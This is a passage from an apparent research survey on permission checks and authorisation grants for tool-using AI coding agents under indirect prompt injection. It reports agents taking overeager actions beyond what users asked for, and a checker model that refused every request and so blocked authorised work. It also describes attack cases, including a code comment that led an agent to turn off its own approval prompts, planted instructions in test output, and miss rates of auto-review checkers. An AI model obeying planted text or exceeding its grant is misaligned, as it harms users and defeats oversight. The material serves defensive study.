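The instruction gives the attacker nothing new, so the first result is less lenient than it may seem. The weakness is letting the invoice choose the payee, which a list of approved payees would address. SARA would probably be stricter. An invoice that requests payment to a particular account suggests an action, so SARA may refuse that account unless the user supplied it, even if the invoice is genuine.

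Siu and colleagues give a harder example, in which a recipe website contains an instruction to pay for ingredients with a particular card. They call this a violation even though the purchase serves the user's task, because only the user should choose the card. Their formula accepts an outside instruction whenever the resulting action serves the task, so it would accept this one unless the separate condition on data flows prevented the payment. To reject the choice of card, a check would need information about which choices the user had left open and which they had kept.

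For coding agents, the value that an outsider influences is often the code itself. An outsider could file an issue falsely claiming that the program should accept expired dates, and an agent that treated this purely as data might still make the change. The edit would pass Dongol's standard, since the reference agent could produce it from the same false report. The operation, the file and the developer's request would all look normal, so someone would have to review whether the change was correct.

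### When the user wanted the injected action

Suppose the developer asks for a push and the issue also contains an instruction to push. Siu and colleagues define an indirect prompt injection as an action that both follows an unauthorised source and fails to serve the user's task. They would not count this push as an injection, because it serves the task. AttriGuard and SARA should allow it, because the developer's request is enough to support it without the issue. MELON would probably block it.

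The answer changes if the developer never mentioned a push but would have wanted one. SARA would block the push because the request does not include it. That would be a mistake only if "authorised" means what the user wants rather than what the user has asked for. A check can act only on the request, so a developer who doesn't want to approve each such push has to include pushes in the request.

### A failure of the model or of authorisation

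Researchers disagree about what kind of problem prompt injection is. Some see it as a failure of the model that better training can reduce. Training can protect choices that are hard to evaluate with a permission check, such as which code to write.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also want models to have better judgement, but they object to training models simply to ignore instructions in outside data, because legitimate emails, issues and documents are full of instructions, some of which matter to the task. They tested SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist prompt injection, in a scenario where the user had asked only for a summary of some emails. When an email claimed that the assistant had permission to reply, SecAlign sent a reply in 88.2% of cases, compared with 54.0% for the original model. They suggest that the training may have suited only simpler situations, in which the model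 should not act on any outside request.

On the other view, which Wei and Xiong share, injection is a way around authorisation. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a form of the confused deputy problem, in which outside content borrows the user's authority. The paper proposes that a check consult two records for each call, one showing who gave authority to whom and the other showing where the content behind the call came from. In run B, the first record would show that the agent may push on the developer's behalf, and the second would show that the idea to push came from an outsider.

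An advantage of this view is that protection need not depend on the model resisting every attack. Dongol analyses a published attack on GitHub Copilot in which a comment in a source file led the agent to turn off its own approval prompts and then run a command. A better-trained model might have ignored the comment, but the attack also required a permission system that let the agent edit the setting controlling those prompts. In Dongol's formal model, the attack fails if the agent cannot change that setting and approval for commands is withheld, even if the language model obeys the comment.

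Dongol found a similar weakness in recorded games where players asked a model to guard an account with a secret code. One short input that did not contain the code gained access to 43 accounts. Ordinary software that compared the input with the code would have refused it every time.

That remedy works because a secret code has an exact correct answer, which a developer's request usually lacks. Someone still has to decide whether "fix the failing date test" includes changing a shared configuration file or adding a dependency. An automatic check would need some of the judgement that, on the first view, the model should supply. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian therefore suggest using both a model to interpret the situation and separate software to verify the claims on which the model's decision depends.

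## Binding authority to what the user granted

Before the agent reads issue 412, the harness can use trusted input, such as the developer's request, to record a grant, which lists what the agent may do for this task. The harness then checks every tool call against the grant, so it doesn't have to determine why the agent proposed a push. Text in the issue may still lead the model to propose one, but it cannot add a push to the grant. Because runs A and B can have different grants, the check no longer receives identical inputs, as the indistinguishability argument requires.

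### Having a tool and having permission for a call

Many agents have no such check, because the software frameworks used to build them don't supply one by default. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) distinguishes deciding which tools an agent has from authorising each call with its actual arguments. For example, an agent with a refund tool may be entitled to refund one customer but not another. Checking the format of the arguments won't catch an unauthorised refund, because an attacker's account number can be correctly formatted.

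The June 2026 audit covered the public source code of three frameworks. All three let developers limit an agent's tools, but none checked by default whether argument values were authorised.

| Framework | Default checks | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | The tool exists and, in common cases, its arguments have the right form | A mandatory check of the argument values |
| LlamaIndex | The tool exists | A check of the argument values before the tool runs |
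| Stripe Agent Toolkit, for payments | The action is on a permitted list and within the limits of the Stripe key | A check of each payment's amount, customer and other details |

Developers can add their own checks or human approval. Mellafe Zuvic did not examine Stripe's remote server, which may have further controls. The audit also did not cover Claude Code or Codex, both of which can compare a command's arguments with permission rules.

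To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed model output that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain executed the call on a simulated payment system. Mellafe Zuvic's own control, ScopeGate, refused the same call because the account was not on the operator's approved list. ScopeGate applies five rules in order:

1. The operator's policy must list the tool.
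2. Every restricted argument must have an approved value.
3. A payment must be a finite amount between zero and a set maximum.
4. If the policy requires one, the call must have an idempotency key, an identifier that stops a retry from repeating the action.
5. ScopeGate refuses any call that fails a rule or causes an error.

None of 48 prepared attempts to bypass ScopeGate succeeded, though they had exposed a bug in an earlier version, which accepted a payment whose amount was not a number. A model that could see the reasons for each refusal made 29 unauthorised attempts over 40 rounds, and ScopeGate blocked them all. In a separate test, it allowed all ten legitimate calls, but ten are too few to show that it rarely blocks them.

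This kind of check matters most for agents that run on cheaper models. In a companion test of 27 models, the cheaper ones attempted unauthorised calls in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for flagship models.

ScopeGate's policy must not come from any model's output, even indirectly, because an injection could then change the policy as well as the call. The operator writes it in advance, so the same policy applies whatever the user requests. ScopeGate allows the push in both run A and run B if the policy lists the public remote as an approved destination, and refuses both otherwise. Allowing one and refusing the other requires a separate grant for each task.

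### How CapScope creates and checks a grant

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes CapScope, which creates such grants for the coding agent Pi. Before the agent starts, CapScope makes a separate call to a language model, giving it the developer's request and the names of the project's files and folders, but not the files' contents. This preflight model predicts which files and commands the whole task will need. Ordinary code then checks the prediction and turns it into a set of capabilities called the ceiling, which stays fixed for the session unless the user approves an addition.

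Each capability is a pair (*e*, *φ*). The effect *e* is reading, writing or executing, and *φ* is a test of the call's arguments. For a file, the test might accept any path inside the source folder, after the harness has resolved symbolic links and "..". For a command, the test checks whether the program and its arguments begin with an approved sequence, and every part of a compound command must pass.

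An agent may delegate part of the task to a sub-agent, a separate agent with its own context. The delegating agent proposes capabilities for the sub-agent, and the harness may add some that the sub-agent's role normally requires. If *C*′ is the resulting set and *D* is the ceiling, the sub-agent receives

*C*″ = {*c*′ ∈ *C*′ : *c*′ ⪯ *c* for some *c* ∈ *D*}.

Here *c*′ ⪯ *c* means that both capabilities have the same effect and *c* accepts every argument that *c*′ accepts. Permission to write to the source folder can therefore become permission to write to one file in it, but not the reverse. If a sub-agent delegates further, its own capabilities replace *D*.

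The harness stores a separate set of capabilities for each agent outside the models' contexts, where no model can read or change it. When an agent proposes a call to tool *t* with arguments *a*, the harness looks only in that agent's set. The call may run only if the set contains a capability (*e*, *φ*) for which

effect(*t*) = *e* and *φ*(*a*) is true.

Otherwise, the harness blocks the call and tells the model. These capabilities differ from the tokens Hardy proposed because the agent still names files and commands as text, and the harness looks up whether the agent has permission.

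Separate capability sets matter because a repair needs one agent to read untrusted test output and another to edit the source. In an example from Bouras and colleagues, a runner sub-agent runs the tests for a login system and a patcher sub-agent edits the code. An attacker plants an instruction in the test output to put a new signing key in a source file, which would let the attacker forge login tokens. A single policy for the whole task would allow this edit because the repair requires access to the source. CapScope blocks it because the runner, which read the planted text, has no capability to write files.

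### How well CapScope worked

Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope with the model qwen3.5-flash on five small Python repairs. They planted an instruction in one of five places: the project's README, its AGENTS.md file, a file of reusable instructions, a comment in the code, or the test output. The instruction was to take an action that could be normal in another task, such as running a project script, but was unnecessary for the repair.

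In every arrangement, an orchestrator, a runner, a patcher and a verifier shared the work. Each arrangement had 75 runs, three for each combination of task and location.

| Arrangement | Runs in which the planted action took effect | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No permission policy | 47 | 72 | 145 s |
| One fixed policy for all tasks | 46 | 70 | 140 s |
| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 | 68 | 194 s |
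| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 s |

The fixed policy barely helped because it blocked familiar dangers, such as reading password files, while the planted instructions involved ordinary project actions. The shared policy for each task was also created before any agent read the planted text. It removed permissions the task did not need, but the attacker could still use the rest. Most of CapScope's advantage therefore seems to come from giving different agents different permissions.

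With CapScope, the model still proposed the planted action in 34 of the 75 runs, so most of the protection came from the harness's refusals. All three successful attacks used AGENTS.md. Bouras and colleagues write that an attack can still succeed if a sub-agent's grant is broader than its work requires, or if the planted text influences how the orchestrator describes the work and so which capabilities the sub-agent receives. In either case, the attack cannot exceed the ceiling.

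Only two of CapScope's seven failed repairs resulted from a ceiling that was too narrow. In both, the preflight model had omitted permission to write to the source. In two others, the runner proposed the right edit but the orchestrator did not pass it to the patcher. The remaining three ended with passing tests but exceeded the time limit.

With CapScope, runs took more than twice as long on average as with no policy, partly because five of them reached the 15-minute limit. The median with CapScope was 208 seconds. The model proposed the planted action in 34 runs and tried it more than once in 27 of them, so some of the extra time came after refusals. A user could end these attempts sooner by rejecting the first one, but the experiment had no user.

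These results cover one model and five small repairs. The researchers planted one instruction per task and reused it in all five places, so the tests do not measure how CapScope would perform against an attacker who adapts to it. Larger changes might need files and commands that the preflight model fails to predict.

CapScope does not replace a sandbox. Under CapScope, as under any rule that allows `npm test`, a permitted test program can write to files that the runner could not edit directly. Search commands such as `grep` can also read files outside the folders that an agent's read capabilities cover. CapScope also does not track where confidential data goes.

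### The push under CapScope

In run A, the developer mentions the push in the request, so the preflight model should include a capability for it. In run B, the developer mentions only the repair. If the preflight model includes only the capabilities the repair needs, the harness will refuse the push no matter how persuasive the issue is.

This protection depends on the preflight model's interpretation of the user's request, which can be wrong even though the request itself is trusted input. If the model treats a push as the usual end of a repair, it may add a push capability in run B too, and the harness will then enforce that mistaken grant.

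The capability in run A also needs to be precise. If it accepts every command that begins with `git push`, text in the issue could lead the agent to choose another branch or remote. Even a capability for `git push public fix-dates` would be too broad, because CapScope accepts extra arguments at the end, which Git would treat as more branches to push. The command also doesn't specify what the branch contains, so a permitted push could still publish copied customer data.

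### Authority as a set of effects

Wei and Xiong propose AGAC (Agentic Access Control), a model in which a grant lists effects instead of commands. An effect consists of an action, a resource, any recipients and, where relevant, an amount. For the push in run A, the effect would be disclosing the branch's contents to everyone who can read the public remote.

An AGAC grant contains a set *C* of permitted effects for one task. It can also require approval, set a time limit or budget, and specify which sources may settle details that the user left open. To check a call *c*, the harness uses its effect contract *κ*(*c*), a signed list of everything the call could do with its particular arguments. The call may run only if

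*κ*(*c*) ⊆ *C*.

The harness blocks a call if it has no contract for it. The push passes this test in run A because the grant includes disclosure of the branch, but fails in run B because the grant doesn't include that disclosure.

Wei and Xiong prove that data cannot widen authority, meaning that the check permits only effects in *C*, whatever untrusted text the agent reads. Such text can influence which call the agent proposes and what arguments it contains, but the harness then works out the contract for that exact call and permits it only if every effect in the contract is in *C*.

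The proof is short because the check directly enforces the conclusion. Its practical value depends on whether a real system satisfies its assumptions:

- Grants and contracts arrive through a signed channel that untrusted text cannot alter.
- Every effect passes through the check.
- Each contract lists every effect that the call can have, or Effects(*c*) ⊆ *κ*(*c*).

Without the last assumption, what actually happens may differ from what the check permits. If a tool forwards data and its contract omits this, the agent can cause a disclosure that the grant didn't allow.

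Accurate contracts are hard to write for shell commands such as `npm test`, because the project's test program could do almost anything. Without a sandbox, an accurate contract would list so many effects that the harness would refuse to run the tests under any narrow grant. A sandbox could block some of these effects, and the contract could then omit them. Wei and Xiong acknowledge that people will have to assemble contracts for many outside services from documentation, code analysis and observed behaviour, without proof that the contracts are complete.

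Wei and Xiong have not measured how many attacks AGAC stops, how much legitimate work it blocks or how long its checks take.

### What untrusted text can still change

Untrusted data can still influence the agent's choice among the effects that the grant permits. Suppose a user lets an agent send a summary to Alice, and a document the agent reads contains an instruction to copy Bob. AGAC blocks the copy to Bob. But if the user has approved both Alice and Bob as possible recipients, the document may influence which of them receives the summary.

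AGAC can narrow this choice by treating sources differently. For example, a grant may let the agent take the manager's address from the company directory but not from an expense receipt. Even if the grant fixes every argument, untrusted text can affect which permitted actions the agent takes, how often it takes them and whether it finishes the task. Limits on repetition need a record that sub-agents share. Otherwise, under a limit of one purchase, two sub-agents could each make one.

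In the date test, CapScope and AGAC would permit both the correct repair and an edit that adds a hidden flaw, if the agent may change the files involved.

### Who writes a narrow grant

The preflight model in CapScope doesn't receive issue 412, which explains what is wrong with the date test, so it may have to permit edits throughout the source folder. The agent could identify the right file by reading the issue, but the grant has to exist before the agent reads it.

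The harness can start with a narrow grant and prompt the user to expand it. AGAC would first search for a plan that fits the existing grant, then show the user any additional effects that another plan requires. CapScope can also request a single extra capability. These requests would have the same weaknesses as other approval prompts.

A precise grant is easier to write if the request itself determines every detail. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, developed PAuth for tasks that use online services. Each service uses a language model to translate the user's request into the call it should expect. If a user asks to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from their Chase account, Chase expects a payment to Citi of

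Citi balance ÷ 4.

Citi signs a record of the balance so that the agent cannot alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a $100 payment but asks the user about a $101 payment. In the tests, PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 unauthorised calls.

PAuth assumes that the request is unambiguous and that the user has reviewed it carefully. "Fix the failing date test" does not specify a particular edit the way "a quarter of my balance" specifies an amount. Surapani and colleagues also warn that a manipulated request could produce a broader grant than the user intended.

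Language models often grant more access than a task needs. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) reports a test in which a main agent chose tools and files for its sub-agents. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the precision of file permissions was 35.4%, so most of the file access it granted was unnecessary. The researchers trained the model on examples based on written procedures, which state what each step requires. Precision rose to 59.5%, and task completion rose from 45.0% to 56.6%. Narrower grants therefore need not reduce task completion, although the training may also have made the model better at the tasks.

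*Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which frontier models omitted permissions that a task needed and also granted unused or sensitive ones. Telling models to be stricter would not be enough to fix both problems, because a stricter model might grant fewer excess permissions but omit more of the ones the agent needs.

A model can also make mistakes when it turns a correct description into formal rules. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) reports that the baseline method in its tests left out the required condition from 60% of policies that depended on who owned a resource and 44% of those that depended on the resource's status. A permission for "the assigned nurse", for example, could become a permission for every nurse. Such rules can compile without errors, so a developer would have to check their meaning to find the mistake.

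Research on enforcement has largely overlooked these errors. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) found that the access-control papers it reviewed all assumed a correct policy. None studied what happens when someone grants too much because a narrower rule takes more work to write. CapScope's two failures from a missing permission give some evidence about granting too little, but only from small projects.

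### Permissions that outlast their purpose

A grant that is narrow when the agent starts can become too broad once part of the task is finished. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes an agent that adds a timeout setting to one source file and then needs to change a second. Once the second change passes its tests, the agent no longer needs access to that file, but most permission systems leave it in place.

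Santos-Grueiro's system, PORTICO, uses a written contract for each task. The contract lists the agent's initial permissions, further permissions it may request, and the events that end them. When a request matches the contract, PORTICO gives the agent a handle, a temporary capability for a particular file and operation. In the timeout example, PORTICO cancels the handle for the second file when the tests pass. It runs the tests itself because the model could wrongly state that the work was finished.

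Santos-Grueiro isolated the effect of revoking permissions by comparing PORTICO with a version that granted the same handles but never revoked them. Both completed all ten tasks and stayed within the contract. When the agent later tried to use an old handle, PORTICO refused in all ten runs and the other version allowed it in all ten. This confirms that revocation worked as designed, but the test did not measure how often agents or attackers would reuse old permissions in practice.

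Another experiment tested whether permissions on request could make a narrow initial grant practical. It covered 37 coding tasks, with five runs of each.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Runs that stayed within the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed narrow grant | 21% | 100% |
| PORTICO, with further permissions on request | 87% | 100% |
| Ordinary allowlist | 97% | 92% |

Requests recovered most of the work the fixed grant had blocked. PORTICO enforced the same contracts that Santos-Grueiro used to score the runs, so the 100% figures do not show that the contracts were right. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long the contracts took to write. PORTICO's standard rules also prohibit every `git push`, so the developer in run A would need an exception.

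Ending permissions too early can stop legitimate work. In another 42 runs on real Python projects, PORTICO completed 31 tasks, while the version that never cancelled permissions completed all 42. Some contracts ended access before the agent had finished, and others had no trusted way to restore it. Sometimes the model did not request a new permission when it needed one.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information or permissions between tasks, found many ways to grant and check permissions but almost none to revoke them or let them expire.

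Ending a permission in the harness leaves the developer's saved credentials unchanged. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) reports that one common kind of broad GitHub token lets an agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can access. A program the agent starts might use such a token without making another tool call for the harness to check.

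*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends a separate service that issues short-lived credentials for each operation. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) proposes tokens that also limit the number of calls and can only become narrower when an agent passes them to a sub-agent. In run A, such a service could issue a credential for one push to the fix-dates branch.

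The harness also has to check, immediately before an action takes effect, that permission is still valid. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) tested what agents do when their authority changes during a task. Giving a GPT model a tool to look up the current status reduced its unauthorised completions from 25 to 2. But the model didn't always use the tool, and the tool could not reveal every kind of change. A final check by the harness would run whether or not the model used the tool.

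AGAC gives each grant a version number. When someone revokes a grant, the harness refuses new actions under the old version and may be able to cancel actions already in progress. It cannot recall information that has already left the system. If the developer revokes permission after the branch reaches the public remote, other people may already have copied it.

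## How well AI models judge authorisation

A grant cannot cover every step of a repair in advance, and prompting the user about the remaining steps encourages them to approve out of habit. Coding products now leave many of these decisions to a model-based checker, a language model that decides in the user's place whether a proposed action is authorised. The checker receives the developer's request, so it has some basis for allowing the push in run A and blocking it in run B.

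### How auto mode reviews an action

Claude Code's auto mode uses such a checker. Interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code now start in this mode, according to Anthropic's documentation. When Anthropic introduced the mode, it explained that many actions not caught by a deny or ask rule never reach the checker either.

| Action | Treatment in auto mode |
|---|---|
| Reading and searching files, or a call that matches a narrow allow rule | Runs without review |
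| Editing a file inside the project | Runs without review, because the developer can inspect the change in version control |
| Shell commands, web requests, outside tools, new sub-agents and file operations outside the project | Goes to the checker |

Claude Code ignores allow rules that would let the agent run any code, such as one that allows every Python command, because those rules would bypass the checker. Anthropic concedes that its list of such rules is incomplete.

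In the date test, the repair goes ahead without review, so the checker would not catch a hidden flaw that the issue led the agent to add. But the push reaches the checker because it is a shell command.

The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations, which might lead the checker to accept a bad action, and the tool results, where hostile text usually arrives. In run B, the checker receives the push command and the request to fix the test, but not the passage in issue 412. It can still detect that the developer never mentioned a push.

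Removing tool results also removes evidence the checker could use. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job abc123, the checker cannot tell whether the agent found that identifier in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation. In its tests, adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the checker worse at catching actions that went beyond a request. Giving the checker only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

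The review has two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no, with instructions to err towards blocking. An action that passes runs immediately. If the first stage flags the action, the model considers the same input again and reasons before it decides. The model has instructions to treat everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

These instructions favour blocking the push in run B, but the default settings Anthropic originally described make an exception for pushes to the session's working branch. Anthropic has since made the checker consider whether a push goes to a public, private or trusted destination. Whether the model blocks the push therefore depends on how it weighs these rules.

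Sub-agents need extra checks because the main agent's instructions take the place of the user's message, so any task would look authorised to the checker. The checker reviews these instructions when the main agent delegates the work, while it can still compare them with what the user said. It then reviews the sub-agent's actions before the results return to the main agent. A separate program scans tool results for likely prompt injections and adds a warning to the agent's context when it finds one.

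### Miss rate and false-block rate

A checker can make two kinds of error. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, give a formula for each. Let *yᵢ* be 1 if action *i* is outside the authorised scope and 0 if it is authorised, and let *bᵢ* be 1 if the checker blocks the action and 0 if it allows it. Then

miss rate = Σ *yᵢ*(1 − *bᵢ*) / Σ *yᵢ*

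false-block rate = Σ (1 − *yᵢ*)*bᵢ* / Σ (1 − *yᵢ*).

The miss rate is the share of unauthorised actions that the checker allows, and the false-block rate is the share of authorised actions that it blocks. Assessing a checker requires both rates, because one that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero but a false-block rate of 100%.

Anthropic's original figures show how the two stages exchange one error for the other.

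| Stages used | Ordinary calls blocked (of 10,000) | Overeager actions allowed (of 52) | Synthetic data leaks allowed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The ordinary calls came from Anthropic's employees. The overeager actions were real cases in which Claude tried a dangerous action that went beyond the request, and either an employee refused it or someone flagged it later. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 30%.

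In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker recognised the danger but interpreted something the user had said too broadly. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes) has not mentioned a force push, which overwrites a branch's history.

Even a low false-block rate can produce more wrong blocks than right ones if unauthorised actions are rare. If 10 of 10,000 calls are unauthorised, a checker that misses 17% of unauthorised calls and blocks 0.4% of authorised ones would block about 8 unauthorised calls and about 40 authorised ones. About five in six blocks would be mistakes, although the agent can often continue another way.

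### Newer figures from Anthropic and OpenAI

In August 2026, Anthropic published several further tests. In one, auto mode blocked 89% of 1,053 commands, while paid testers who saw the same commands as permission prompts blocked 13.6%. Auto mode's miss rate was therefore 11%, but the commands were chosen to be obviously dangerous. Anthropic did not publish a false-block rate for this test.

In another test, the safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the checker, mainly by giving it more information about the repository. The checker's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across those attacks and a separate set that Anthropic had not seen.

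A third test involved 72 prompt injection scenarios, each attempted ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But an average of 0.09% succeeded when the same models ran without the checker, so there were almost no successful attacks for it to prevent. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83% when Codex's own checker, Auto-review, was on. The sandbox may account for part of that reduction, because full access removes it.

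This evaluation also used attacks that were fixed in advance and had been optimised against an older Claude model. Later that month, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time.

Codex's checker normally reviews only requests to leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them, and the checker approved 713 of the other 720.

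The checker approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved, which implies a false-block rate of 0.9% if those users were right. On synthetic cases, it missed 9.7% of overeager actions and 0.7% of prompt injections that involved running an attacker's code, revealing secrets or uploading data. The miss rate for injections rose to 9.8% when the researchers included destructive deletions and data tampering, partly because the checker classified some of those cases as too minor to block.

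OpenAI also gives its checker different evidence. According to OpenAI's documentation, the Codex checker receives the user's messages, the proposed action, relevant tool outputs and some of the agent's messages. The tool outputs and agent messages give it more information about what a command would affect, but they may also contain text written by an attacker. Trębacz and colleagues report that, in tests, the checker could be misled into approving commands.

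### Requests with deliberately vague limits

The companies' tests mostly used actions that someone had already recognised as dangerous. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead tested auto mode on ordinary requests whose limits were unclear. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests to delete old Git branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files.

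The requests vary in how directly the user asks, how many objects the wording might cover, and whether the work affects a development or a shared production system. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812". A reference answer lists the jobs the agent may cancel and those it must leave alone, including some with similar names.

Ji and colleagues ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 in isolated containers and examined all 253 actions that would have changed something.

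| Actions | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that reached the checker | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| The 93 file edits that skipped it | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |

The edits made up 36.8% of the actions. The checker did not review them because the benchmark stored its lists of jobs, services and files in the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the expected command, it often edited the list directly. The researchers found no sign that it was trying to avoid review.

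This share would probably be lower in many software projects, where deleting an entry from a local file does not delete anything on a server. But for teams that manage their servers through configuration files in the repository, an unreviewed edit can have the same effect as a command that auto mode would have checked.

The checker seemed to respond more to the apparent danger of an action than to whether the user had authorised it. When the work moved from a development to a production system, the miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but the false-block rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of tasks safely in auto mode and 29.7% without permission checks. Most of the improvement came from tasks that involved restarting services, where the safe completion rate rose from 43.8% to 59.4%.

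Ji and colleagues tested the version of auto mode available in April 2026 and ran each request once. A language model labelled which actions were unauthorised, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

Ji and colleagues describe the reference answers as a mechanical application of the limits in each request, but some requests don't state those limits. The broadest requests refer to "the stale jobs" without the word "my", yet the reference answer still protects jobs that don't belong to the user. If the checker disagrees with the reference answer in such a case, it may have judged badly, or it may never have received the rule it was supposed to apply.

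### The same actions with the scope written down

Yang and colleagues separated these explanations in November 2026. They ran AmPermBench on Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, and recorded each product's decisions about its own agent's actions. They labelled the actions with programs that applied the reference answers, so the labels did not depend on another model's judgement.

| Product | Checker model | Miss rate | False-block rate |
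|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | Qwen 3.7 Max | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Codex and Qwen Code blocked a larger share of the authorised actions than of the unauthorised ones. Claude Code did slightly better, but for all three products the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

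Each checker judged different actions, so the table does not rank the products. By default, Codex reviews only requests to leave its sandbox, but in this test it also had to request approval for commands inside the sandbox. Its checker may have approved many of these commands because their effects were contained.

#### Stronger models and more information

Yang and colleagues then resubmitted the recorded actions without running them, so they could change one condition at a time. Switching from the usual model to a stronger one from the same company did not reduce misses, which went from 77 to 82 out of 84 for Codex and from 25 to 26 out of 35 for Qwen Code.

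When Claude Code used Claude Opus 5.5 as its checker, the model refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage. Claude Code blocks an action when its checker gives no verdict, so the refusals accounted for the entire fall in misses, from 10 to 1 of 24. They also raised false blocks on a separate set of 224 authorised actions from 23 to 134.

The researchers also tested nine models, one of them in two versions, on the same 227 actions, using a common procedure based on Qwen Code's checker. Across the ten settings, the share of unauthorised actions missed ranged from 29% to 87%. The setting that best separated authorised from unauthorised actions missed 29% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 30% of the authorised ones.

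Giving the models more information about the targets did not lower the average miss rate, which was 58% with the usual inputs, 62% with tool outputs added and 59% when the models also received details such as each object's owner and status. False blocks fell from 25% to 16%. The effect varied between models. With both additions, the share of unauthorised actions that Claude Sonnet 5 missed fell from 80% to 56%, whereas GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 36% to 53%.

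#### Rules that nobody had stated

Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tool outputs. The missing rules limited which objects the agent could change, by owner, software component or environment. For example, a checker can't tell that deleting a colleague's file is unauthorised from the file's ownership alone. It also needs the information that the user meant only their own files.

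Yang and colleagues therefore added one sentence to each request to state the permitted scope. For a request to delete old files, the sentence might allow only files in the development environment that belong to a user called Alex and to the login component. It did not list the files. The products' own checkers then judged the same actions again.

| Product | Miss rate before | Miss rate after | False-block rate before | False-block rate after |
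|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The "before" figures differ from the earlier ones because the researchers repeated the decisions. The Codex range covers two runs, and the fall in Codex's false blocks could be due to chance. All the other changes were statistically significant.

In the common procedure, the average miss rate fell from 58% to 9% and the average false-block rate fell from 25% to 9%, so the checkers had not just become stricter.

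Tool outputs became useful once the models had rules to apply to them, reducing the average miss rate from 9% to 2%. The improvement was largest when the agent cancelled a job by its identifier, because the command does not contain the owner's name. The models missed 60% of unauthorised cancellations with the rules alone, and 4% when they also had the outputs. Claude Code and Qwen Code withhold tool outputs from their checkers.

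Some remaining errors came from the way Codex combines authorisation with risk. OpenAI says its checker can approve low-risk actions, as well as high-risk actions that the user has sufficiently authorised. In the second Codex run with stated scope, the checker rated authorisation as low for 76 of the 84 unauthorised actions. It blocked all 46 of these that it rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk. Its explanations for 15 of those 16 mentioned that the action was reversible, small or limited in scope.

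#### Running the tasks again

The statements also changed what the agents tried to do. When all three products repeated the 128 tasks with the scope written down, they proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code. Qwen Code often left tasks unfinished after trying to write to memory files, which the harness did not allow.

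These runs cannot show how well the checkers would have caught unauthorised actions, because there were none. But they suggest that much of the original problem began before the check, because an agent that doesn't know the limits has to guess them. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found the same tendency in a larger collection of operations tasks, in which agents crossed at least one boundary in 55.8–67.8% of runs.

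Yang and colleagues took the statements from the reference answers, so each was complete and correct. A developer's own statement might leave out an exception or name the wrong environment. The study did not test such statements or measure how much work it takes to write good ones.

### The same operation under different permissions

A checker might also score well by learning that some operations are usually dangerous. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, prevent this by keeping the operation the same and changing the evidence that authorises it. Their benchmark, AuthorizationPairs, has 50 written scenarios, each with two contexts that permit the operation and two that forbid it.

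For example, an employee may issue a refund while a manager's delegation is active, but not after the manager has withdrawn it, even if the amount and recipient are the same. A checker that always allows or always blocks refunds gets one of these two cases wrong.

Three people with experience in security labelled the 200 contexts independently and agreed unanimously on 186. They settled the rest by discussion. The researchers kept 160 contexts for testing and ran eight checker configurations on them.

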